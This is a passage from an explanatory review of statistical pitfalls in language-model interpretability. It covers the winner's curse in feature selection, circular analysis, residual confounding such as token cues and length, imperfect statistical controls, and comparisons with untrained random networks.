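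A researcher can also choose the label after seeing the scores. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, compared each neuron with many concepts and assigned it the one with the highest AUROC. The best of many AUROCs will usually exceed 0.5 even for a neuron that represents none of the concepts. As a baseline, the study replaced each concept's tokens with a random set of the same size and again took each neuron's best score. Unlike a comparison with 0.5, this baseline accounts for the advantage of choosing the best of many scores.

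Differences between analyses can be much larger than chance errors. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranks the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) of a model that reads both images and text. Rankings from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but rankings from different types of query shared a median of only 55. Held-out data of the same kind would have confirmed either list almost completely. If a researcher tries both types of query and publishes the one with the more impressive heads, the result may replicate well for that type of query and still be misleading about the heads in general.

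### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Using the same data to choose a question and to answer it is called double dipping or circular analysis. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) trace concerns about it to the economist Koopmans in 1949, and quote the statistician Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". The problem became well known in neuroscience in 2009, when Kriegeskorte and colleagues documented it there and Vul and colleagues argued that it explained many of the very high correlations researchers had reported between brain activity and personality or emotion.

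Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels, often 200,000 of them. Suppose a researcher scans 30 people and correlates each voxel's activity with a personality score. At that sample size, a correlation needs to be about 0.57 in size to reach p < 0.001. If no voxel had any relation to personality, about 200 would still pass that threshold. Averaging the sizes of those 200 correlations and reporting the result as the strength of the relationship is circular, because the average would be at least 0.57 whatever the true strength. Picking the top 20 latents in a screen and then plotting how well they separate the same texts is circular in the same way.

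Confidence intervals don't help if they ignore the selection. Neufeld and colleagues simulated studies that picked the largest of many estimates and gave it an ordinary 90% interval. With no real effects, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. The figure was 78% with medium effects and 89% with strong ones, because a strong effect is nearly always selected for its true size rather than for noise in its estimate. They found a similar failure when a researcher sorts cases into clusters and then uses the same data to test which measurements differ between them. When no real groups existed, the 90% interval contained the true value only 37% of the time. A researcher who clusters texts by their activations and then tests which features differ between the clusters makes the same mistake.

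Cremers and colleagues measured the inflation in data from 485 people who had watched short films of moving shapes. They correlated each voxel's response with agreeableness, a personality trait. The strongest correlation in the full sample was 0.25, which is probably too high because it was the maximum across voxels. They then drew eight random samples of 30 people and used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel could pass only if its correlation was more than twice as large as the strongest one in the full sample. The voxels that passed in one sample almost never passed in another.

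Small samples also make widespread effects look localized. In a simulation by Cremers and colleagues, 72% of 4,713 voxels had weak correlations with behaviour, with absolute values between 0.05 and 0.14. With 150 people, a study detected fewer than 9% of these voxels, but every simulated study detected at least one. The typical result was a few isolated spots with large correlations, although the true correlations were weak and widespread. Cremers and colleagues call this the "localizationist bias". A feature screen on a few hundred texts could similarly report a dozen strong "hallucination neurons" when thousands of neurons each had a slight association with hallucination.

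### A direct measurement in genetics

A genome-wide association study tests variants across the genome for association with a trait, usually at a threshold of p < 5 × 10⁻⁸. It works like a feature screen, with variants in place of features. Jiang and colleagues randomly split 367,644 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, into three equal groups. They ran an association study of body mass index in one group and used the other two for fresh estimates. They did this 100 times, with a new random split each time.

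A median of 39 variants passed per split. Over the 100 splits, 359 regions of the genome contained a variant that passed at least once, but only seven regions did in every split. Jiang and colleagues compared each variant's average association in the splits where it passed with its average over all splits. The associations were 1.5 to 5 times too large for variants that only just reached the threshold in their best split, and 10 to 25% too large for variants whose smallest p-value was about 10⁻¹³.

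These figures fit the formula derived above. The genetic threshold corresponds to c = 5.45, and with that value the formula gives 1.5-fold inflation for t = 3.9 and fivefold inflation for t = 1.1. The true inflation was probably somewhat higher than measured, because the average over all splits came from the same participants whose chance errors had helped the variant pass the threshold.

Inflated associations do not necessarily overturn a study's conclusion. Jiang and colleagues then used the variants to estimate the effect of body mass index on coronary artery disease. The bias shifted the estimates, but every analysis still found that a higher body mass index increases the risk. In a feature screen, too, the direction of a strong association is more reliable than its size.

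### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to split the texts in two, select features on one part, and estimate their effects on the other. The errors in the second part had no influence on the selection, so the estimates are unbiased whatever the selection rule was. This holds even for a rule as vague as "the latents that looked interesting", which the other two remedies below cannot handle.

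Using only half of the texts for selection reduces statistical power. In the screen with 200 texts per group and 10,000 features, it lowers the chance that a feature with a true d of 0.7 passes the Bonferroni threshold from 99% to 65%. For a true d of 0.3, the chance falls from 6% to 0.7%.

A researcher can recover much of this loss by letting more features through the first stage. Suppose the researcher takes the top 100 features from the first half of the data and tests them on the second half, correcting for only 100 tests. If nearly all of the 10,000 features are unrelated to the label, the feature with a d of 0.7 now passes both stages about 92% of the time. The researcher should then report the held-out estimates for all 100 features, because reporting only those that pass the second test would bring back the winner's curse. The largest of the 100 estimates would still be somewhat too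 high, though far less so than the largest of 10,000.

New text for a language model is often easy to obtain, which makes splitting the data easier than in genetics or brain imaging. If a label such as "French" applies to millions of available texts, the researcher can collect a second sample. Splitting is harder when a label depends on rare behaviour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had 61 failures, so a split would have left about 30 in each half.

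A researcher who keeps adjusting a feature list after looking at the held-out results turns the held-out data into a selection set, so scores on those data can become inflated too. Hu and Tang measured this kind of inflation by letting models rewrite their instructions over many rounds, scoring every version on the same small selection set, and then scoring the final version on 600 held-out questions. The final selection score exceeded the held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes confidence intervals for interpretability experiments that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results, which protects against stopping when the results happen to look good.

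### Conditional likelihood

If a researcher has no data to spare, they can correct the estimate itself. The conditional likelihood method accounts for the fact that z is reported only if it passes the threshold. It divides the usual likelihood of each possible t by the probability that a feature with that t would pass, and picks the t with the highest result. For a feature well above zero, this amounts to using the earlier table in reverse to find the t whose average reported value equals the observed z.

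With c = 4.56, observed z values of 4.81, 4.99 and 5.54 give corrected values of about 1, 3 and 5, respectively. An increase of 0.73 in the observed value, which is less than its standard error, raises the corrected value by about 4. Corrected estimates are therefore very noisy near the threshold, where features most need correction. Forde and colleagues compared methods on simulated and real genetic data and found that those based on conditional likelihood tended to perform poorly. They also note that the conditional likelihood method treats each variant separately, so it can correct for a threshold but not for ranking.

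A Bonferroni correction widens every interval but does not move the estimate. It also fails when the wrong candidate wins, which is the case that matters most. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and many with a true value of 0. The Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won.

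### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the average of all features. With bell-shaped effects and errors, each estimate should keep a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of its measured distance from the average, the same ratio as in the discussion of ranking. If half of the variance in a table is error, that fraction is one half. In the screen where the top feature was 0.54 above the average, shrinkage would give the correct 0.27.

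A more general version, known as Tweedie's formula, does not assume a shape for the true effects. It estimates t as

z + the slope of log p(z)

where p(z) is the density of observed values across all features. If values just below z are much more common than values just above it, the slope is negative and the estimate moves down, because a high z is then more likely to be a smaller effect plus luck. The correction doesn't depend on any threshold, and since it uses all of the features together it can address ranking bias. It does require the full table.

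This correction is least reliable at the extremes. A table has few features near the top, so the slope of p is hardest to estimate there, and using a single s for all features can shrink an exceptional one too much. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, let the amount of shrinkage vary from case to case. In 167 replicated online experiments at Meta, uniform shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with no correction, and their method reduced it by 21%.

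Mudd and colleagues also explain that shrinkage is enough if each effect is a new draw from the assumed population. If someone tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that pass, they also need a separate correction for selection. The same would apply to a researcher who scores one latent on ten sets of prompts and reports only the sets on which it did well.

Splitting the data is the better choice for most feature screens because it needs no assumptions about the distribution of effects or the selection rule. Shrinkage is useful when the label is rare or when a reader has only the published table.

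### The unmeasured size of the bias in interpretability

No interpretability study appears to have published the effects of its selected features on both the texts used to select them and held-out texts, so the size of the winner's curse in feature screens is unmeasured. The figures from genetics do not apply to feature screens because the bias depends on the number of texts and the strengths of the true effects.

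Hu and Tang use a similar method, but study instructions rather than features. With 16 questions, the winning instructions' measured advantages were on average 5.0 points higher than on held-out data. Shrinkage reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

The closest example involving parts of a network is *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026). Huang removed each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in turn while the model completed a repeated sequence of four words. Huang then chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. On the held-out examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads.

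The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974. The correlation between two such halves estimates s²/(s² + e²), the share of the spread that is real. If the effects themselves correlate about as well as their ranks, chance accounts for only about 3% of the top heads' lead. This is a favourable case, with few candidates and some large effects. A screen of 32,768 latents with mostly weak associations could have a far lower correlation between halves, and therefore a larger bias.

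Some researchers account for this problem as a matter of course. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) calls a head's large effect "selection-conditioned" because the researchers had picked the head for its effect, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses separate texts for training SAEs, selecting features and evaluating them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. Anyone who splits prompts this way can measure the winner's curse in their own results by comparing the selected features' scores on the two sets, using the same metric for both.

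## Residual confounding: features that track what accompanies the label

A feature's score can hold up on held-out texts and still reflect something other than the label, because whatever accompanies the label in the original texts can accompany it in the new ones too. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study of GPT-2, many of the latents that seemed to signal failure probably responded to the words "the keys". The same latents would have ranked highest on new prompts from the same generator, because "the keys" would again have accompanied most of the failures.

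Drawing a text from a collection of maths solutions determines its label, "reasoning", and largely determines its topic, length, style and vocabulary as well. The source is therefore a common cause of the label and these other properties, and the properties affect the activations. Holding them fixed blocks that path between the label and the activations, so researchers usually call them confounders too. Residual confounding is the confounding that remains after a researcher tries to adjust for it, because they left out a confounder, measured it badly or modelled it wrongly.

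### Words, length and unfinished answers

Suppose a latent responds mainly to the word "wait", with these average activations:

| | Text contains "wait" | Text does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Other | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Reasoning adds only 0.1, whether or not the text contains "wait". But if 90% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the others contain the word, the group averages are 1.83 and 0.29, a difference of about 1.5. Using a hundred times as much text would make the estimate of 1.5 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.1.

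Length can have a similar effect. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, selected 1,000 written solutions that had earned a high reward during a model's training as "good reasoning" and 1,000 that had earned a low reward as "bad reasoning", then looked for latents that separated them. The good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words and the bad ones 453. A latent that fired at random on one word in a thousand would fire at least once in 70% of 1,211-word texts and 36% of 453-word texts. With max pooling, its AUROC would be about 0.67.

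The good solutions were also more often finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so a latent that detected only the box would have an AUROC of 0.65. A classifier that used only length, the box and whether the model had closed its reasoning block reached 0.70, give or take 0.20. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Neither classifier used activations, so their scores are a baseline for what the text alone can predict (an untrained network gives another baseline).

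Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is mostly about completeness. Their figures only partly support this, because the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and answer formatting. Other differences in wording, perhaps differences in topic, must therefore matter too. Whether completeness is a confounder here is also debatable. An unfinished solution has no final answer to be correct, so good reasoning earns a reward partly by leading to a finished solution. Researchers should hold completeness fixed if they are studying the quality of finished solutions, but not if they want to predict reward.

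### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma and colleagues tested whether "reasoning" latents respond to words alone. Their reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard maths problems with worked solutions and one of questions on many subjects. Their comparison texts came from a general web collection. They cut all the texts into 64-token pieces, which prevented length from separating the groups, but the topics still differed a great deal.

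They did this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones each combined a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset, and the other eight covered three more models and two other ways of ranking latents. In each, they took the top 100 latents, which also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test. The candidates' average Cohen's d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, so chance does not plausibly explain them.

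The test, called token injection, has four steps:

1. Find the tokens, and the sequences of two or three tokens, on which a latent fires most strongly in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into web texts, in eight different ways. Some put three tokens at the start, scatter them or use them to replace other words, and some insert short sequences or add the words that usually come before.
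3. For each way, compute d between 500 texts with insertions and 500 untouched texts.
4. Classify the latent by the largest of the eight values. A d of at least 0.8 makes it "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially" so and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly" so. Anything lower makes it "context-dependent".

In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes, and 23% to 66% showed a large effect. In two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 43% to 56% of the candidates fell into one of these classes, but only 1% to 8% showed a large effect.

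For one configuration, Ma and colleagues compared the sizes of the activations. Inserting the words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, which they call parity with the 558 on reasoning text. But a few latents with huge activations dominate the mean. The median rose only from 26 to 69, against 144 on reasoning text, so the inserted words probably reproduced only part of a typical latent's response in that configuration. The match may be closer in the other main configurations, since this one had the fewest token-driven latents.

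The two reasoning datasets also produced very different top-100 lists, which shared only 11 to 32 latents for the same Gemma-3 model and layer. If these latents tracked reasoning in general, the lists should overlap more, though maths and everyday questions may involve different kinds of reasoning.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Insertion had not explained the context-dependent latents, so Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of them per configuration to the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini read the texts that activated it most strongly, proposed a pattern that might explain the activations, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive was a text without reasoning that activated the latent above half of its maximum on reasoning texts. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but activated the latent below 5% of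 that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once three of each had met these criteria.

One latent, for example, responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. It fired on a description of wrapping plates separately to pack china, but not on a plain explanation of how to count the minutes between two times of day.

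None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations, or the 126 tested in the other configurations, met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of the 248 as confounds with high confidence.

### How much depends on the definition

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire reliably on reasoning, not to fire on text that merely contains phrases associated with it, and to stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased. A latent for planning would fail this strict definition, although many would call planning, such as working out how to pack china, a kind of reasoning. The word "wait" is also evidence that a writer is reconsidering something, so a useful detector of reasoning might well respond to it.

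They reply that the definition is deliberately strict. Under a looser one, a latent that only detects "wait" could qualify, and steering it could make a model write "wait" more often without the latent representing any reasoning. They accept that their results don't rule out latents that mix a cue with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents. The reply is fair, but it narrows the finding. The results are strong evidence against calling any one of these latents a reasoning feature, but only weak evidence that the latents carry no information about reasoning.

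The search for counterexamples is also a strict test. Finding three in as many as 50 attempts shows that exceptions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues did not run the search on latents with a well-established meaning, such as one for French, so it is unclear how many of those would pass.

Taking the strongest of eight effects makes a token-driven verdict more likely, and the paper does not justify this rule. The main problem is that a latent can respond to one kind of insertion, ignore the other seven and still count as token-driven. The rule can therefore support the claim that some insertion of words activates a latent, but not the claim that the latent responds mostly to words. Chance is a smaller problem. With 500 texts per group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so if all eight effects were equal, the largest of the eight estimates would be too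 high by at most 0.09 on average. A latent that no insertion affected would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2.

A d of 0.2 is also small compared with the average of 0.68 to 1.04 for which the candidates were selected. "Weakly" token-driven latents made up 14% to 25% of the candidates in the main configurations, and most of their scores may come from something other than the tokens. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would have helped too, since the baseline was unmodified text and inserting any token might change an activation somewhat.

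The steering results add little evidence. Ma and colleagues amplified each of the top three latents from one configuration while the model answered benchmark questions. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe these as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering may have damaged the model's output, in which case the results would not show whether the latents represent reasoning.

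### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. They model the activations on a reasoning text as a sum of two parts. One is a cue, such as a recurring word, which always has the same direction and strength c. The other is varied content with total strength b, spread at random over m other directions. The SAE's dictionary contains all these directions, so without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct the activations perfectly.

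The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latents' activations. If the text has the value x in some direction, the best activation z for that direction's latent minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this expression is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces values above λ/2 by λ/2 and sets smaller values to zero.

The cue loses λ/2 only once. The varied content has a typical size of b/√m in each direction, so when m is large nearly all of its values fall below the cutoff and disappear. The theorem states that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

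b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√m/(2b)

and φ is again the height of the standard bell curve. This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows.

Suppose c and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The cue keeps 75% of its size, and so 56% of its squared size, whatever m is. The varied content keeps about 42% of its squared size when spread over 4 directions, but only 0.24% when spread over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

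The theorem concerns stable and varied signals, and the mathematics does not require the stable one to be words or the varied one to be reasoning. The varied content averages zero in every direction, so in the model reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the penalty would favour that direction as much as it favours a cue. The theorem therefore explains how the penalty could favour cues over reasoning, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in trained SAEs. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and note that it leaves out how SAEs learn their dictionaries.

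### What an imperfect control leaves behind

Measuring the confounder and including it in a regression removes all of the confounding only if the measurement is perfect.

Let F be the feature, C the confounder and Y the outcome, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. C has a correlation of a with F and g with Y. F has no effect on Y and is related to it only through C, so their correlation is ag. The researcher can't observe C and uses a measure M instead. M's reliability, R, is the share of its variance that comes from C, and the rest is random error. M then has a correlation of √R with C, a√R with F and g√R with Y.

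In a regression of Y on F and M, the standard formula for the coefficient of F is

(r_FY − r_FM · r_YM) / (1 − r_FM²)

where each r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. Substituting the correlations gives

(ag − agR) / (1 − Ra²) = ag(1 − R) / (1 − Ra²)

The correct answer is zero, but the formula gives zero only if the control is perfect (R = 1) or there was no confounding to begin with. Here are some values for a = 0.7 and g = 0.6, with M also scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

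| Reliability of the control | Coefficient of the feature | Standard errors from zero at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 0.42 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

More data makes the false finding more convincing, because the standard error shrinks while the coefficient stays the same. With a reliability of 0.8, the coefficient is 0.14 at any sample size, which is 1.3 standard errors from zero with 100 texts and about 129 with a million. With around 1,400 texts, this feature would have an even chance of passing the Bonferroni cutoff for 32,768 tests.

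A reliability of 0.8 is easy to end up with. Suppose a classifier sorts texts into two equally common topics and is right 95% of the time on each. Its output correlates at 0.9 with the true topic, so its reliability is 0.9², or 0.81.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, make the general argument with an example. Hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. Over 10,000 simulated summers, the false association was statistically significant 92% of the time.

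The feature may also be a noisy measure of whatever it represents. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated error rates for studies in which both the predictor and the control are unreliable. With 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and reliabilities of 0.8, a test at the 5% level finds a false effect 25% of the time. With reliabilities of 0.4, it does so 76% of the time. The error rate eventually falls at even lower reliabilities, but only because the measures become too noisy for the test to detect any association.

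They recommend models that account for measurement error explicitly. If a researcher has several measures of a confounder, such as topic labels from several classifiers with independent errors, the agreement between them gives an estimate of the reliability. With a single measure, the researcher can assume a range of reliabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. In the notation used here, the corrected coefficient of the feature is

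(r_FY − r_FM · r_YM/R) / (1 − r_FM²/R)

With the correct R of 0.8, this gives zero in the example. If the researcher wrongly assumes 0.9, it gives 0.08.

A control can also fail when it is measured exactly, if the regression assumes the wrong shape for its relationship with the outcome. Suppose a third of the texts are short, a third medium and a third long. A model makes errors on 70% of the long texts and 10% of the rest, and a feature fires on 80% of the long texts and 10% of the rest. The feature is related to the errors only through length, yet the error rate is 42 percentage points higher when it fires. Controlling for length as a straight line from short to long in a linear regression lowers this difference to 17 points. Using a separate category for each length lowers it to zero.

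A researcher could write "we controlled for length" after running either regression. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors often make such claims without having controlled for the variable. A reader needs to know how the researcher measured the confounder and in what form it entered the model.

### Length in preference data

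Length is a well-known confounder in preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which studies models trained to predict these choices, treats length as a confounder partly because people may favour longer answers. If they do, a feature that is merely more common in long answers can appear to explain what people like.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, control for length when measuring each feature's association with human preference. They train a small SAE, usually with 32 latents, on the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses (an embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text). They then fit a separate logistic regression for each latent, with the difference in word count as a control. On LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers,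 a response with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often with length held fixed. A response that refused the request won 31 points less often. Without the length control, features that resemble length appear as preferences.

They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness might otherwise dominate people's choices. This controls for a confounder without measuring it, but the results then apply only to the remaining questions.

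Word count measures length without random error, but the regression assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount, which may be wrong for very long responses. If people respond to apparent effort, word count is only a proxy for it, and the formula for imperfect controls applies again. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis on pairs of responses with nearly equal lengths.

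Length can also be a mediator. If turning a paragraph into a list makes it longer, and people like longer answers, then holding length fixed leaves out part of the list's total effect. Interpreting the coefficient of length in the same way as the feature's coefficient would be the Table 2 fallacy. Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure their features causally affect people's choices.

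### Matching and paired texts

Matching compares only texts that agree on the confounders. In the example with three lengths, a researcher would compare long texts on which the feature fires with long texts on which it doesn't, and find no difference in error rates. The main advantage over regression is that matching needs no assumption about how error rate varies with length. It doesn't correct measurement error, because two texts with the same topic label can still differ in topic if a label is wrong.

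Matching also runs out of texts quickly. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, and many of those will contain no text from one of the two groups. The researcher has to drop the unmatched texts, so the estimate describes only the matched ones. Regression keeps every text but extrapolates to combinations where one group has no texts.

A researcher can instead write matched texts by changing one property of a text and leaving the rest alone. Vig and colleagues did this when they swapped "man" for "nurse". Ma and colleagues inserted cues into text without reasoning, a combination that ordinary data rarely contain. In the earlier table for "wait", the rare cells are reasoning without the word and non-reasoning text with it. Researchers need examples of both to separate the word from the reasoning.

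Such pairs work well when a single word carries the property. Reasoning is harder to isolate, because any change to it also changes the words. Gemini's paraphrases often replaced a first-person account, such as "I need to", with an impersonal explanation. If a latent stops activating on such a paraphrase, the cause could be the pronoun, the verbs or the missing narration of steps. A language model that writes the texts may also add its own style, which becomes a new confounder if the model writes only one side of each pair.

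### SAE latents as controls

Topic and style are hard to measure by hand, so a researcher might use SAE latents to measure them. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) tested this idea in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, although they estimated the effect of an outside treatment, not of a feature. For about 18,000 newsgroup posts, they simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the post was about computers, and they set the true treatment effect to 2. They trained an SAE with 128 latents on embeddings of the posts and used the latents as controls, without access to the topic labels.

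They compared matching with double machine learning, a form of regression adjustment that models both the treatment and the outcome. Averages over 100 simulations were:

| Adjustment | Bias | Intervals containing the true effect | Treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0% | all |
| Matching on a topic model | 0.115 | 0% | 2.2% |
| Matching on all latents | 0.036 | 91% | 0.3% |
| Matching on selected latents | 0.031 | 65% | 15% |
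| Regression on all latents | 0.048 | 0% | all |
| Regression on embeddings | 0.187 | 0% | all |

Matching on all of the latents removed about three-quarters of the bias but kept only 0.3% of the treated texts. To keep more, Zhong and colleagues matched only on latents that predicted the treatment, adding latents until the rest contributed nothing detectable. This kept 15% of the treated texts and left a similar bias, but fewer of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. Regression on the latents also removed most of the bias, but its intervals were so narrow that none contained the true effect, as expected when an imperfect control is used in a large sample.

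The advantage of SAEs was less clear for a collection of EU laws, where each document could cover several of five topics. Matching on all SAE latents and matching on the topic model both reduced the bias from 0.286 to about 0.034, but matching on the latents kept 0.25% of the treated texts, compared with 21% for the topic model. Regression on the latents left a bias of 0.132.

In a feature screen, the feature would take the place of the treatment, which creates a difficulty that Zhong and colleagues did not face. The text completely determines a feature's activation, so if the controls captured everything about a text, any two texts with the same controls would have the same activation, and there would be nothing left to compare. Controlling for every available latent is therefore a poor strategy, especially since some latents may respond to the same thing as the feature under study. The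 researcher has to choose which properties to hold fixed, such as topic, length and the word "wait", and the resulting association is conditional only on those properties.

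## Associations that also appear in untrained networks

A language model's weights are random before training. Its features can still be associated with a label, because its activations depend on the text, which contains information about the label. If negative film reviews use the word "bad" more often than positive ones, any neuron that responds to "bad" will activate differently on the two groups, whether or not the model has been trained.

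Suppose 30% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones contain "bad", and the word raises the pooled activation of a neuron in an untrained network by one standard deviation. The neuron then has a Cohen's d of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With 10,000 reviews in each group, that is 14 standard errors from zero, so the association remains significant after Bonferroni correction for any realistic number of features. It would also replicate on another 20,000 reviews without any training, because the neuron's weights are fixed and "bad" would still be more common in negative reviews.

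### A dead salmon and a random network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest, at p < 0.001 without correcting for multiple tests. Sixteen voxels passed, several in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, but sixteen is not surprising because the processing had smoothed neighbouring voxels together, which makes them tend to pass in groups. After correction for the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed level of 25%.

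Failing to correct for multiple tests was common at the time. In a longer paper on the same scan, Bennett and colleagues found that 60% to 75% of articles from 2008 in five neuroscience journals, depending on the journal, had made the correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had made it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an early language model, with its weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They then correlated the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on sentences it had not been trained on. The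 researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the individual correlations to remain significant after correction. They consider this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

The comparison with the salmon does not hold in these harder cases. The salmon's scan contained no information about the photographs, so any pattern in it was noise, and correcting for noise was enough. A random network does process the text, and its activations carry information about the label. They can therefore predict the label even though the network has learned nothing.

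### Testing against random networks

The same paper proposes a test that uses random networks, instead of chance, as the standard of comparison:

1. Choose a number that measures how good the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out texts, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Make B random networks with the same architecture.
3. Run the whole analysis on each of them and compute the same number.
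4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the test valid for any number of random networks, B, but it also means the p-value can never be below 1/(B + 1). A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least 20 random networks.

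Testing 32,768 features one at a time with a Bonferroni correction would require over 655,000 random networks. Single features also can't be matched across networks, since the twelfth neuron in one random network does not correspond to the twelfth neuron in another. Testing a summary of the whole screen, such as the top feature's score, is more practical and also accounts for the number of features tested.

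The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and after passing through the random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was statistically clear.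 So most of the geographic information that a probe could read from the last layer was already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings were also produced by training, this baseline measures only what training the layers adds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests.
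- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the kind under study fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between estimand and claim:** the researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another.

The example with 300 sentences combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and random networks expose much of the mismatch by showing that a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Neither helps with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. If two features both beat the random networks, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

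### SAEs trained on random networks

Many researchers judge SAE latents by whether someone can describe what they respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this standard separates trained transformers from random ones. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared.

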